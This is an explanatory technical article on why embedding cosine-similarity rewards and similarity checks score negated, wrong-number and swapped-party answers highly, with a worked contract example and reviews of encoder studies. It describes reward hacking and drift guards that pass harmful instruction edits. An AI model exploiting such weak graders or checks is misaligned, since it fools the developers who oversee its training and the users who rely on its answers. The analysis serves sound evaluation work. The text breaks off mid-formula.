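# Embedding similarity as a reward: why negated and factually wrong answers score high

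## How embedding similarity is used as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, a program gives each one a score, called the reward, and the training software adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In arithmetic or programming, a few lines of code can often check whether an answer is right. Checking a sentence or a paragraph is harder because there are many ways to write a correct one. A common shortcut is to reward the model for output that resembles a reference answer, which is the dataset's answer to the question.

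An embedding reward uses sentence embeddings to measure how closely an output resembles a reference answer. A sentence embedding is a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, that a neural network (the encoder) computes for a whole text. Texts on similar subjects tend to get similar embeddings even when they use different words. The reward is high when the output's embedding points in nearly the same direction as the reference answer's. This similarity depends more on topic and wording than on truth, which is a problem because a sentence and its negation share a topic and nearly all their words.

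### One contract clause and five answers

Suppose a company wants a model that answers questions about its contracts. One prompt asks who may end a certain contract early, and with how much notice. The reference answer is "Northwind may end the contract with 30 days' notice". Northwind is an invented firm, and Contoso, also invented, is the other party to the contract. The model might write any of these:

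| Candidate | Text | Correct? | Word overlap with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful rewording | Northwind is free to terminate the agreement if it gives thirty days' warning | Yes | 0.16 |
| Negated copy | Northwind may not end the contract with 30 days' notice | No | 0.90 |
| 90-day copy | Northwind may end the contract with 90 days' notice | No | 0.80 |
| Contoso copy | Contoso may end the contract with 30 days' notice | No | 0.80 |
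| Off-topic answer | The cafeteria opens at eight on weekdays | No | 0.07 |

The last column is the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. It doesn't use an encoder, so anyone can check the figures by counting words. The one correct answer has a score much closer to that of the text about the cafeteria than to those of the three wrong answers about the contract.

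The 90-day copy is wrong about how much notice the contract requires, and a firm that relied on it could stay in a bad deal two months longer than it had to. The sentence isn't false on every reading, though, because a party that may leave on 30 days' notice can presumably give 90.

### From prompt to update

Training repeats one cycle many times. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to the same prompt, with some randomness so that they differ. A program or model called the grader gives each answer a reward. The training software then changes the policy's weights slightly. According to *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, OpenAI's guide to its hosted version of the method, the platform runs this cycle over the whole dataset, often more than once. The customer supplies the prompts and the grader.

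With an embedding reward, the grader passes the output and the reference answer through the encoder separately, then compares the two resulting lists of numbers.

What those numbers capture depends on how the encoder was trained. Developers typically train encoders on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and the passage that answers it, or two phrasings of one sentence. Contrastive training moves the embeddings of matching texts closer together and those of non-matching texts further apart (a later section gives the loss function). Much of the demand for encoders comes from search. A lawyer who searches for "ending the contract early" wants to see both the clause that permits it and the clause that forbids it, so a good search encoder places both near the query. Grading answers is a different task, and good search performance is little evidence that an encoder can do it.

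The comparison itself is cosine similarity. If u is the embedding of the output and v the embedding of the reference answer, then

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The dot product u · v is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The length ‖u‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For example, the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 12 + 12 = 24 and each has length 5, so their cosine is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. Doubling every entry in one list would not change the cosine, because it depends only on direction. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle and −1 means opposite directions. Nothing in the formula makes opposite directions correspond to opposite meanings.

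The grader returns the cosine as the reward, perhaps with negative values set to zero, since hosted services commonly expect a score between 0 and 1. The update then needs to know which answers to make more likely, and a raw reward of, say, 0.8 can't tell it that. It might be the best answer in the batch or the worst. Many training programs therefore use the group-relative advantage, which the algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimization) made common. For G answers to one prompt, with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

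Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. (Some versions leave out the division.) The update makes an answer with a positive advantage more likely and an answer with a negative advantage less likely, roughly in proportion to its size. The general level of the scores drops out. If a grader adds 0.3 to every reward, all the advantages stay the same.

A perfect grader would score the five Northwind answers 1 for the faithful rewording and 0 for the other four. The mean would be 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4, so the rewording would have an advantage of +2 and the others −0.5 each. A grader that detects only the topic would give 1 to the four answers about the contract and 0 to the one about the cafeteria. The cafeteria answer would then have an advantage of −2 and the others +0.5 each, so the negated copy would be reinforced as strongly as the correct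 answer. Both graders are extreme cases chosen for easy arithmetic, not measurements of any encoder. A real encoder may do better than the topic detector, or it may do worse, because nothing prevents the negated copy, which contains all nine of the reference's words, from outscoring the rewording.

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing better at the intended task. It requires no intent from the model, because each training update strengthens whatever scored well. *Evaluators*, Fireworks AI's guide for customers of its training service, gives two examples. A reward for length can produce verbose nonsense, and a reward for valid JSON (a standard data format) can produce valid JSON with the wrong contents. For an embedding reward, the equivalent is an answer that reads like the reference but gets the facts wrong.

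Service providers suggest ways to notice this, but some are more useful here than others. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* tells customers of its hosted training service to watch the average reward on the training prompts and on a separate validation set, and to treat a large divergence as a sign of possible reward hacking. But the same grader scores both sets, so if negated answers earn high cosines on the training prompts, they will probably earn them on the validation prompts too, and the two averages will rise together. OpenAI's *Graders* recommends comparing the grader's scores with the judgment of human experts, since a model that has hacked its grader will score well with the grader and badly with the experts. That comparison can catch the Northwind errors, provided that the experts check the answers for the word "not".

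### Why people choose it

One reason to train on cosine similarity despite these problems is that the alternatives also have faults, and some are worse on this kind of question.

The simplest alternative is a string check. One that OpenAI offers returns 1 if the output contains a given piece of text and 0 if it doesn't. A developer might reasonably check for "30 days", but the negated copy and the Contoso copy would both pass, while the faithful rewording would fail because it has "thirty". OpenAI and Microsoft also offer metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which researchers developed for machine translation and summarisation. These give partial scores by counting shared words and phrases, and the overlap column in the table shows how they would be likely to rank these answers. The main attraction of embedding similarity is that an encoder has a chance of recognising that "terminate the agreement"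 and "end the contract" mean the same thing, so a model can use its own wording and still earn a reward.

A second language model could read both texts and judge the answer, which can work much better but costs more. OpenAI's sample code for such a judge allows up to 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words) of output per verdict, because the judge may reason before it scores. An encoder processes the answer once and generates no text. For 1,000 prompts with eight answers each, one pass through the dataset takes 8,000 verdicts from a judge or 9,000 short encoder runs, one for each answer and one for each reference answer, whose embedding the developer can store and reuse. On Microsoft's service, grading charges count towards a $5,000 limit at which the system automatically pauses a job. Speed matters too, and Fireworks AI advises customers to aim for evaluations that finish in seconds, because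 slow ones delay the whole run. Microsoft also warns that model graders are nondeterministic, so the same answer can get different scores, whereas an encoder gives the same text practically the same embedding every time.

Embedding similarity also gives partial credit. OpenAI recommends a smooth score over a pass/fail one so that training can register small improvements. If a strict grader gives 0 to all eight answers, every reward equals the mean, so the advantage formula gives zero for each answer and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Cosine similarities almost never tie, so they almost always provide some signal.

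Fireworks AI tells customers that 0-or-1 scoring works well for many tasks, and that they should use gradual scores when they can meaningfully distinguish partial successes. The 90-day copy is arguably a partial success because it has the right party and the right power but the wrong number, so half marks would be defensible. The negated copy differs from the reference by a single word but is completely wrong, so it would get 0 on Fireworks AI's suggested scale. Cosine similarity can reflect that distinction only through whatever the encoder happened to learn.

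A careless judge might well give partial credit to the negated copy too. In OpenAI's sample code, the judge is instructed to give 0.5 to an answer that is "somewhat similar in meaning" to the reference.

### Where a developer can use it

Anyone who runs their own training code can use any reward they like. Hosted services are more restrictive, and the best-known one never offered an embedding reward as a standard option for training.

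OpenAI has a cosine metric, which embeds the output and the reference with the company's text-embedding-3-large encoder and computes their similarity. OpenAI marks it as "only available for evals", so customers could use it to test a model but not as a reward for training one. Microsoft's list of text-similarity metrics for reinforcement fine-tuning is the same as OpenAI's except that it omits cosine. Neither company gives a reason for excluding it.

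Both services let customers write a grader in Python, but this does little to get around the restriction. The code runs without network access, so it can't call an embedding service, and it has to fit into 256 kilobytes, which is far too small for the weights of a modern encoder. A customer could embed the reference answers beforehand and store the embeddings in the dataset, but the outputs would still have to be embedded during training, when the policy writes them. The Python environment includes scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library that can compute a cosine between word counts, but this again measures word overlap. Microsoft is also testing an endpoint grader that calls a remote address to get a score. This could in principle reach an encoder, but it is in private preview and Microsoft hasn't published the interface.

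In OpenAI's case the question is becoming historical, because the company is closing both services. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced on 3 June 2026 that it would end its Evals platform. Existing evals would become read-only on 31 October, and the dashboard and API would shut down on 30 November. The October change took place, since OpenAI listed Evals as read-only in November. OpenAI's *Changelog* doesn't mention a postponement of the final shutdown in its entries up to 24 November, but *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026), published the day after the deadline, still described it only as scheduled. The shutdown probably happened on time, though neither source confirms it.

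OpenAI is ending fine-tuning in stages. On 7 May 2026 it closed the service to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that hadn't run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new jobs until 6 January 2027, a deadline that was unchanged as of November. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. Reinforcement fine-tuning may have ended earlier, because OpenAI supported it only on o4-mini, which it planned to shut down on 23 October 2026. By November o4-mini was no longer on the list of upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with OpenAI having kept to that date.

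Other services leave more to the customer. Fireworks AI's customers write their own scoring code, and its advice to batch calls to outside services implies that the code can make them. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, is more explicit. On its Bedrock platform, a customer can supply the reward as a Lambda function, a small program that runs in the customer's own AWS account. AWS's *Setting up reward functions for open-weight models* says the function can call external services and other models and run for up to 15 minutes. *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models* allows external services for Amazon's own models too. A developer can therefore send each output to an embedding model, compute the cosine with the reference answer and return it as the reward. The templates AWS lists for Nova cover tasks such as mathematics with known answers and format checks, but not embedding similarity.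 AWS does tell customers to give the best answer "a clearly higher score".

The sample record in AWS's description of the data format is a case where this would be difficult. A user asks whether there is a dedicated security team, and the model replies that, as an AI, it does not have one. The reference answer has two fields, a verdict ("No") and a sentence of explanation. Removing "not" from the model's reply would reverse the answer but leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. A developer who rewards only the cosine similarity between the reply and the explanation therefore relies on the encoder to reflect that one word in the embedding.

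## Why a negated answer scores close to the original

The embedding of a negated answer stays close to that of the original for two reasons. First, "not" is only one word among many, so it carries little weight in any method that adds up the contributions of separate words. Second, a neural network could learn to give "not" more weight, but the texts that encoders are trained on do little to teach this.

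### A sentence as a sum of words

A toy encoder shows how little one word can affect embedding similarity. The encoder gives each word its own vector of length 1, with the vectors of different words at right angles, and embeds a sentence as the sum of its words' vectors. If neither of two sentences repeats a word, the dot product of their embeddings is the number of words they share, and the length of each embedding is the square root of the number of words in that sentence.

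Take a sentence of n words and add a "not". The two versions share n words, and their embeddings have lengths √n and √(n + 1), so

cos = n / (√n × √(n + 1)) = √(n / (n + 1))

This is 0.961 for a 12-word sentence and 0.995 for a 100-word one. If the writer replaces a word instead of adding one, the versions share n − 1 words and both embeddings have length √n, so

cos = (n − 1) / n

which is 0.917 for 12 words and 0.990 for 100. A replacement costs about twice as much as an addition because it takes an old word away as well as bringing in a new one.

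The reference answer about Northwind's contract has nine words. The toy encoder gives the five candidate answers these scores:

| Candidate | Correct? | Words in the candidate | Words shared with the reference | Toy cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful rewording | Yes | 13 | 3 | 0.28 |
| Negated copy | No | 10 | 9 | 0.95 |
| 90-day copy | No | 9 | 8 | 0.89 |
| Contoso copy | No | 9 | 8 | 0.89 |
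| Off-topic answer | No | 7 | 1 | 0.13 |

The order is the same as with the Jaccard index, because every changed word counts equally, whether or not the change matters. Replacing "end" with "terminate" counts as much as replacing "30" with "90", and the faithful rewording makes many harmless changes.

Adding a single "not" lowers the score by roughly 1/(2n), where n is the number of words in the answer, so the drop shrinks as the answer gets longer. A 12-word answer loses 0.039 and a 100-word answer only 0.005. Replacing four words in the 100-word answer still gives a score of 0.96, about the same as the 12-word answer with one "not". Four words are enough to get the party, notice period, start date and governing law of a contract all wrong. A score of 0.99 on a 100-word paragraph could result from either a harmless synonym or a false number.

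The toy model leaves out a lot. In real encoders, words with related meanings have related vectors, so "terminate" lowers the similarity less than a random word would. More importantly, modern encoders are transformers, networks in which every layer recomputes each word's vector using the words around it. A "not" can therefore alter the vectors of "may", "end" and "contract" before the encoder combines them into one embedding. In principle, a single word could reverse the direction of the whole embedding.

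An older kind of encoder, which averages fixed word vectors, comes much closer to the toy model. (Averaging gives the same cosine as adding, since cosine ignores vector length.) Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*, tested one along with 59 transformer encoders. Their dataset, HEROS, contains 1,000 Reddit comments, each rewritten in six ways, such as replacing one word with a synonym or an antonym, or negating the main verb. With averaged word vectors, the negated comments scored 0.988 against their originals, while the comments with a synonym scored only 0.861. At the dataset's average length of about 14 words, the toy model predicts roughly 0.97 and 0.93. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because Chiang and colleagues adjust their cosines for the fairly high similarity between even random pairs of sentences. But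 the order is as predicted, and "not" seems to change the score even less than an ordinary word does, probably because it is so common that its vector lies close to those of other common words.

### What encoders learn from

A transformer can do better than this if its training rewards it for doing so. The HEROS results include several encoders built on the same network, MPNet, which developers trained on different collections of text pairs:

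| Training pairs | Similarity after a synonym swap | Similarity after negating the main verb |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and their answers | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Paraphrase collections, including NLI data | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| 32 datasets of all kinds, 1.17 billion pairs (two versions) | 0.92 and 0.92 | 0.91 and 0.90 |

The synonym scores hardly differ, so the change is almost entirely in how negation is treated. According to Chiang and colleagues, the question-and-answer version has low sensitivity to negation because, as in search, a sentence and its negation can both match the same question. An encoder that learns from such pairs therefore gains nothing by separating them.

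The paraphrase collections include data for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. In contrastive training, a contradiction serves as a hard negative, a text that looks like the original but that the encoder must place further away. This directly trains the encoder to be sensitive to "not". The training isn't always enough, and the smallest encoder in this group still scored negated comments slightly above those with a synonym. Chiang and colleagues suspect that it was too small to express the difference.

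The last row of the table matters most for choosing an off-the-shelf encoder, since general-purpose encoders learn from large mixtures like this one. Only 0.24% of the pairs were NLI data, and the encoder trained on this mixture had almost none of the paraphrase version's sensitivity to negation.

The benchmarks developers use to compare encoders also favour shared topic. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, points to the scale human annotators use to rate the similarity of two sentences. Rescaled to 0–1, it gives 0 to sentences on different topics, 0.2 to sentences that share only a topic, 0.4 if they also share some details, and 0.6 if they are roughly equivalent but differ in something important. A sentence and its negation can't get 0 on this scale because they share a topic. The scale was not meant to measure whether an answer is true, so it doesn't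 suit a developer who wants false answers to earn no reward.

Cao tested how far current encoders follow that pattern, using sentence pairs from the STS benchmark, a standard collection of such ratings. Cao used a rule-based tool to negate the first sentence of each pair, then checked whether an encoder placed the original closer to its negation or to the second sentence. When annotators had rated the pair between 0 and 0.2, the negation was closer in 99.27% of cases, as expected, since the second sentence was usually about something else. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was still closer in 51.57% of cases. For pairs rated from 0.8 to 1, the second sentence was closer in 77.25% of cases.

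Suppose the policy writes two answers, an almost perfect paraphrase of the reference and a copy of the reference with "not" inserted. If Cao's figures carry over, the grader gives the wrong answer the higher reward nearly a quarter of the time. If the paraphrase is only roughly equivalent to the reference, that rises to close to half the time.

In one of Cao's examples, the reference sentence is "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", and annotators rated its similarity to "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" at 0.96. The toy model, which only counts words, gives that paraphrase a cosine of 0.67 because it shares five words with the reference. Negating the seven-word reference by adding one word gives 0.94. The nine encoders that Cao tried scored the negated version between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the toy model's score. They scored the paraphrase between 0.82 and 0.95, much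 closer to the annotators' score, so they had learned a good deal about which different words mean the same thing. But they had learned very little about which small words reverse a sentence's meaning, and the negated version still scored higher than the paraphrase on eight encoders and tied with it on the ninth.

Newer encoders seem to be improving. Cao also used a harder test, SemAntoNeg, where an encoder must pick the true paraphrase from three candidates that mix negations with antonyms. Two widely used older encoders scored 31% and 35%, about the same as the 33% expected from guessing. Eight newer ones averaged 59%, and the best of three encoders built on large language models scored 82%. The other two scored 55% and 59%, no better than much smaller encoders, so size alone doesn't explain the higher scores.

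### The signal for "not" is there, but weak

If adding "not" barely changes the score, the encoder may be discarding the word, or recording it in a way that hardly affects the cosine similarity. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) distinguished between these explanations for CLIP, a model that embeds images and captions in the same space.

They first compared the embeddings of "X" and "not X" for many everyday objects and found that the text encoder does record the negation. Adding "not" moved the text embedding by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction across objects. The direction was also roughly right, since ranking images by this shift alone put an image without the object above an image with it 70% of the time.

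The full similarity score makes almost no use of the embedding's information about negation. Searches for "a X" and "no X" ranked the images almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.94. For the query "no X", an image without the object outscored an image with it only 11% of the time, far worse than guessing, because mentioning the object raises the scores of images that contain it. Variants of CLIP that other researchers had retrained to handle negation or sentence structure scored between 9% and 19%. Alshehri and colleagues also split each embedding into the part explained by the object's name and the remainder, then enlarged the remainder. This raised the success rate on negated queries from 12% to about 66%, so the embedding must still contain the information about negation.

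The geometry of cosine similarity helps to explain how a sizeable shift can have so little effect. For two embeddings of length 1 that lie a distance d apart,

cos = 1 − d²/2

A shift of 0.31 therefore gives a cosine of about 0.95. Squaring makes small distances smaller still, so an embedding can move by nearly a third of its length and lose only a twentieth of its score. (In the toy model, a "not" in a 12-word sentence moves the embedding by 0.28, which is much the same.)

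CLIP is trained on image captions and would be a poor choice for grading written answers, so these figures don't transfer directly. But the same pattern appears in encoders for sound. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) compared queries for audio clips on two model families. In both, a negated query was slightly closer to the affirmative query than to a paraphrase of itself. In one family, reversing a query's meaning moved the embedding only 12% as far as changing the requested sound.

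How much a negation lowers the cosine varies between text encoders and between phrases. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), a study of software that reads medical reports, gives cosines from three encoders for short clinical phrases. "History of diabetes" and "No history of diabetes" scored 0.82, 0.56 and 0.97. The encoder that gave 0.56 scored "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" at 0.87, which is the toy model's score for both pairs. A developer who tested only the diabetes phrases would have greatly overestimated how well that encoder separates a phrase from its negation.

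### Why the usual test exaggerates the problem

Researchers have known for years that negated sentences get high scores. In *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2019), Blagec, Xu and colleagues trained encoders on 1.7 million medical articles and compared their scores on three sets of sentence pairs. All six models scored the negated pairs and the antonym pairs higher on average than pairs that experts had rated as highly similar. On one model, the negated pairs averaged 0.967 and the similar pairs 0.706. There were only 13 negated pairs, 7 antonym pairs and 11 similar pairs, so Blagec and colleagues didn't test for statistical significance.

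The problem also affects neural metrics that learn to score a text against a reference. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) includes an example in which BLEURT-20, a well-established metric of this kind, gives a negated sentence a score of 0.67. Anschütz and her colleagues then trained an encoder and a metric on negated sentences.

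When negated pairs score higher than paraphrased pairs, the encoder may be insensitive to negation, or it may simply respond strongly to shared words. People naturally negate a sentence by adding or changing a word or two, and they paraphrase it by replacing most of the words, so the negated pairs in such a test share far more words than the paraphrased pairs. Lexical overlap is therefore a confounder, something that varies together with the property under test, and results like these don't establish that embeddings can't represent negation.

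In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited checks in AI agent software that compare two texts by cosine similarity and make a decision at a fixed cut-off. In his test material, a natural reversal had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.72 with the original, while a complete rewording had an overlap of about 0.06. Similarly, the negated copy of the Northwind answer shares more words with the original than the faithful rewording does.

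The remedy is to write four variants of every sentence, so that each decision (same or opposite) occurs with both kinds of wording (close or distant). For the Northwind reference, the four could look like this, with the overlap in brackets:

| | Same decision | Opposite decision |
|---|---|---|
| Close wording | Northwind may end the contract with 30 days' warning (0.80) | Northwind cannot end the contract with 30 days' notice (0.80) |
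| Distant wording | Northwind is free to terminate the agreement if it gives thirty days' warning (0.16) | Northwind isn't free to terminate the agreement even if it gives thirty days' warning (0.15) |

The usual test compares the bottom left cell with the top right one. A fair test compares cells in the same row.

Frias built such sets for 20 original sentences, giving 80 pairs in all. Ten of the sentences tested whether an encoder can tell if two hypotheses are the same, and the other ten tested whether it can tell if a rewritten instruction keeps its constraint. He balanced the word overlap without running any encoder, so that no encoder could influence the choice of sentences. He then tested nine encoder set-ups on each task, for 18 combinations.

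Frias reports the results as AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random correct item above a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC of 0 means that every incorrect item outranks every correct one.

On the usual, unmatched comparison, the AUROC was exactly 0.000 in 13 of the 18 combinations, meaning that every reversal scored higher than every faithful rewording, and it was at most 0.040 in the rest. With overlap held equal, the same encoders on the same material had AUROCs between 0.440 and 0.815. The toy model, which only counts words, would get 0 on the unmatched comparison and about 0.5 on the matched one. Some encoders were therefore no better than a word counter, while others clearly detected something about meaning.

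The best encoders, bge and mxbai, were even better at telling a complete reversal from a paraphrase when both shared about 72% of their words with the original, with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.90 across the two tasks. The set-up that Frias found in a working product, nomic-embed-text with its embeddings cut to 256 numbers, did much worse, scoring 0.535 on one task and 0.440 on the other. Restoring the embeddings to full length made little difference.

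An earlier version of Frias's own analysis didn't control for word overlap. It found that reversing a sentence's meaning moved its embedding less than rewording it did in all 180 cases, by factors of 2.6 to 10.3. Frias planned to make this a headline result until a review of his claims showed that the reversals shared most of their words with the originals, while the rewordings shared almost none. When he matched the overlap, reversing the meaning moved the embedding more than rewording did in 29 of 36 comparisons.

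Good encoders do detect when a sentence has been turned into its opposite, contrary to the common claim, but they respond even more strongly to wording. In Frias's tests, all nine set-ups separated close wording from distant wording almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.975.

HEROS supports this correction, although Chiang and colleagues present it mainly as evidence of insensitivity. Its negated and synonym comments both overlap heavily with the originals, but a negation usually adds a word while a synonym replaces one. In the toy model, that difference alone raises the negation's score about 0.04 above the synonym's at HEROS's sentence length. Most of the encoders that scored negations above synonyms did so by about that much or less. The antonym comments allow a cleaner comparison because they replace the same single word as the synonym comments. All 60 encoders, even the averaged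 word vectors, scored the synonym above the antonym.

Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) encountered the same confounder in *Sentence Smith* while building a different test. Their program converts a sentence into a graph of who did what to whom, changes the graph (for instance by adding a negation) and turns it back into text. They tested the results against two collections of paraphrases because the collections differ in how closely the paraphrases match the original wording. The average word similarity between a sentence and its paraphrase was 0.9 in one collection and 0.4 in the other, which ChatGPT wrote.

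That lower figure matters for rewards because the policy is a language model too, and its correct answers will often be worded quite differently from the reference. Training batches aren't balanced for word overlap with the reference. But the policy doesn't see the reference, so many of its wrong answers won be one-word edits of it either. When right and wrong answers differ equally from the reference in wording, a strong encoder can usefully favour the right ones. The risk is in prompts where the wrong answers are closer to the reference in wording than the right ones are, and a developer can't tell from the reward which prompts those are.

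### The same score in working software

Frias also tested software that people use. The main case was a "drift guard", which checks whether a rewritten instruction still means the same as the original and should raise an alarm when their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. He gave it 56 edits that broke the meaning of an instruction, and it raised no alarm for any of them. The similarities ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997.

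One of the instructions was "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness". Changing "withhold" to "administer" gave a cosine of 0.9608 with the original. The original has 11 words, so the toy model would give at most 10/11, or 0.91. The real encoder's score was even higher than this word-count limit, presumably because "withhold" and "administer" are both used in connection with drugs and patients and so have related vectors.

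A cut-off of 0.60 was plainly too low, and the guard also let through all 15 of the faithful rewrites that Frias used for comparison. But a better cut-off would hardly have helped. Even when Frias chose the cut-off using the test results, the guard's balanced accuracy never got above 0.58. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful edits caught and the share of faithful rewrites passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

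The component in Frias's audit closest to an embedding reward was an answer grader in LlamaIndex, a popular library for building applications on language models. It embeds an answer and a reference, and by default passes the answer if their cosine similarity is at least 0.8. On Frias's material it accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the encoder, and it accepted right answers only 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points more often. Frias checked the test suites of four such components and found no case where two texts share their wording but differ in meaning, which may be why the developers hadn't noticed the problem.

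The problem remains when an embedding reward has no cut-off, as is normally the case. Frias also checked the raw scores, and the averages for right and wrong pairs differed by between 0.0009 and 0.087. The group-relative advantage can magnify small gaps because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, but it magnifies differences due to wording by the same factor, and those are usually larger.

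Frias then tried the repairs a developer would probably think of first. He fitted their settings on the balanced sentences and tested them on two sets of edits, one from his own project and one written separately. He had earlier tested a third repair, which replaces the encoder with an NLI cross-encoder, a model that reads both texts together and judges whether they contradict each other.

| Repair | Measure | Project's own edits | Separately written edits |
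|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to mxbai, the encoder that did best in the audit | Balanced accuracy | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Take word overlap into account along with the cosine | Balanced accuracy | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| NLI cross-encoder | AUROC | 0.831 | 0.533 |

Switching the encoder failed on both sets, even though mxbai could separate reversals from paraphrases when word overlap was equal. The edits in these sets weren't matched for overlap, so differences in wording affected mxbai's scores more than differences in meaning.

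Correcting for word overlap failed, although Frias had predicted that it would work. The correction discounts a high cosine when the two texts also share most of their words, so it depends on faithful rewrites having low overlap. They did in the project's own set, where Jaccard values ranged from 0.11 to 0.50, but in the separately written set the values ranged from 0.06 to 0.79 and the assumption no longer held. A team that tested the correction only on its own examples would have seen a result of 0.750 and concluded that it worked.

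The result for the NLI model is weaker evidence because the separately written set had only 30 harmful edits and 10 faithful rewrites. The 95% confidence interval for the AUROC runs from 0.36 to 0.71, so the check could be useless or moderately good.

Small numbers limit the rest of the audit too. There were ten pairs in each cell for each task, and Frias says that most of the results for a single level of overlap could, taken alone, be due to chance. A single annotator labelled the pairs. One language model, working for one person, wrote the sentences, which are mostly short instructions about software or clinical work. Even the "separately written" edits came from another session with a model, not from another person. The contrast between the unmatched and matched comparisons is large enough to hold despite these limits, since a perfect inversion of ten pairs against ten would arise by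 chance only about once in 500 times. The exact AUROC of any one encoder may not hold, so a developer would do better to repeat the test on their own kind of answers than to pick an encoder from Frias's ranking.

The drift guard did slightly worse than guessing on negated instructions, with AUROCs of 0.433 and 0.442 on the two sets of edits. It did much worse on changed quantities and units, at 0.160 and 0.067. On the project's own edits, it did worst when "must" was weakened to "should", scoring 0.000, and it scored 0.125 on the same change in the other set. Edits of these kinds kept the embedding closer to the original than most faithful rewrites did.

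## Wrong numbers, swapped names and plausible errors

Frias's drift guard did even worse on instructions with a changed quantity than on negated ones. The 90-day copy among the Northwind answers has this kind of error. Much of the problem comes from how encoders process digits.

### Numbers

Before an encoder processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the encoder looks up a learned vector for each one. Some tokenizers have one token for "30" and another for "90". Others cut numbers into single digits, so the two numbers share the token "0". *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested 24 encoders, seven of which split numbers this way. With either kind of tokenizer, nothing in the input indicates that 90 is three times 30.

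The encoder has to learn that from context, and the contexts are nearly the same. Both numbers come after "within" and before "days", and they turn up in contracts, invoices and return policies. A network that learns by predicting missing words will therefore give them similar vectors, much as it does for "Monday" and "Tuesday". Contrastive training could separate them, but only if it included enough texts that differ in their numbers and little else. Opitz and Michail suspect that this training puts too little pressure on encoders to separate them.

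In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace and colleagues (2019) trained simple models to recover a number's value from the vector for that one word. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 modern encoders on whole sentences in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*.

Deng and colleagues began with questions about financial data, each with one number and a "greater than" or "less than" condition. A language model wrote the opposite version of each question, bringing the total to 1,000. It then wrote two answers to each question that differed only in the number. For "Which stocks have a P/E ratio above 200?", the stock's ratio is 220 in the right answer and 180 in the wrong one. An encoder passes if the question's embedding is closer to the right answer's than to the wrong one's, so guessing scores 50%. They also made 17 variants of the dataset with the numbers in other formats.

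The average accuracy was 54%. Five of the models were encoders of the older, smaller type and six were built on large language models (the other two were commercial). Averaging the scores of individual models gives these results for some of the formats:

| Number format | Example | Five older-type encoders | Six LLM-based encoders | All 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One digit | 8 | 52% | 60% | 56% |
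| Two digits | 77 | 51% | 54% | 53% |
| Four digits | 3035 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four digits with a comma | 3,035 | 51% | 50% | 51% |
| One digit after "0." | 0.8 | 52% | 68% | 62% |
| Percentage | 8% | 53% | 65% | 60% |

The LLM-based encoders do clearly better than the others on short numbers but not on long ones. Notice periods such as 30 and 90 days fall in the two-digit row. With 1,000 questions, a model has to score above about 53% to be distinguishable from guessing, so most of the encoders showed no reliable ability to compare two-digit numbers. One LLM-based encoder did no better overall after fine-tuning on financial text.

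Deng and colleagues partly blame tokenizers, which often break long numbers into pieces. But writing the numbers out as words helped only slightly, so tokenization can't be the whole explanation. The encoders also did much better on "above" questions than on "below" questions. That would happen if they tended to favour the larger number however the question was phrased, and some of their correct answers would then be luck.

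This test is harder than grading against a reference answer, because the encoder must relate the number to a condition as well as register it. To reward a match with "30 days", it only has to register the number. Another experiment by Deng and colleagues is closer to reference grading. They wrote 1,000 copies of a sentence about a shareholder named John Smith, changing only the size of his holding from 1 to 1,000, and compared each with the next. On Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a large recent encoder, the cosines clustered near 1. The bare numbers were easier to tell apart without the sentence. The dilution that the toy model predicts for "not" therefore affects numbers too, and a wrong figure in a full sentence lowers the reward very little.

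The number may still be in the embedding. Deng and colleagues trained a linear model to predict the number in an answer from the answer's embedding, and concluded that the older encoders reveal it more readily than the LLM-based ones. Their own figures suggest the opposite. They report adjusted R², which is

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − p − 1)

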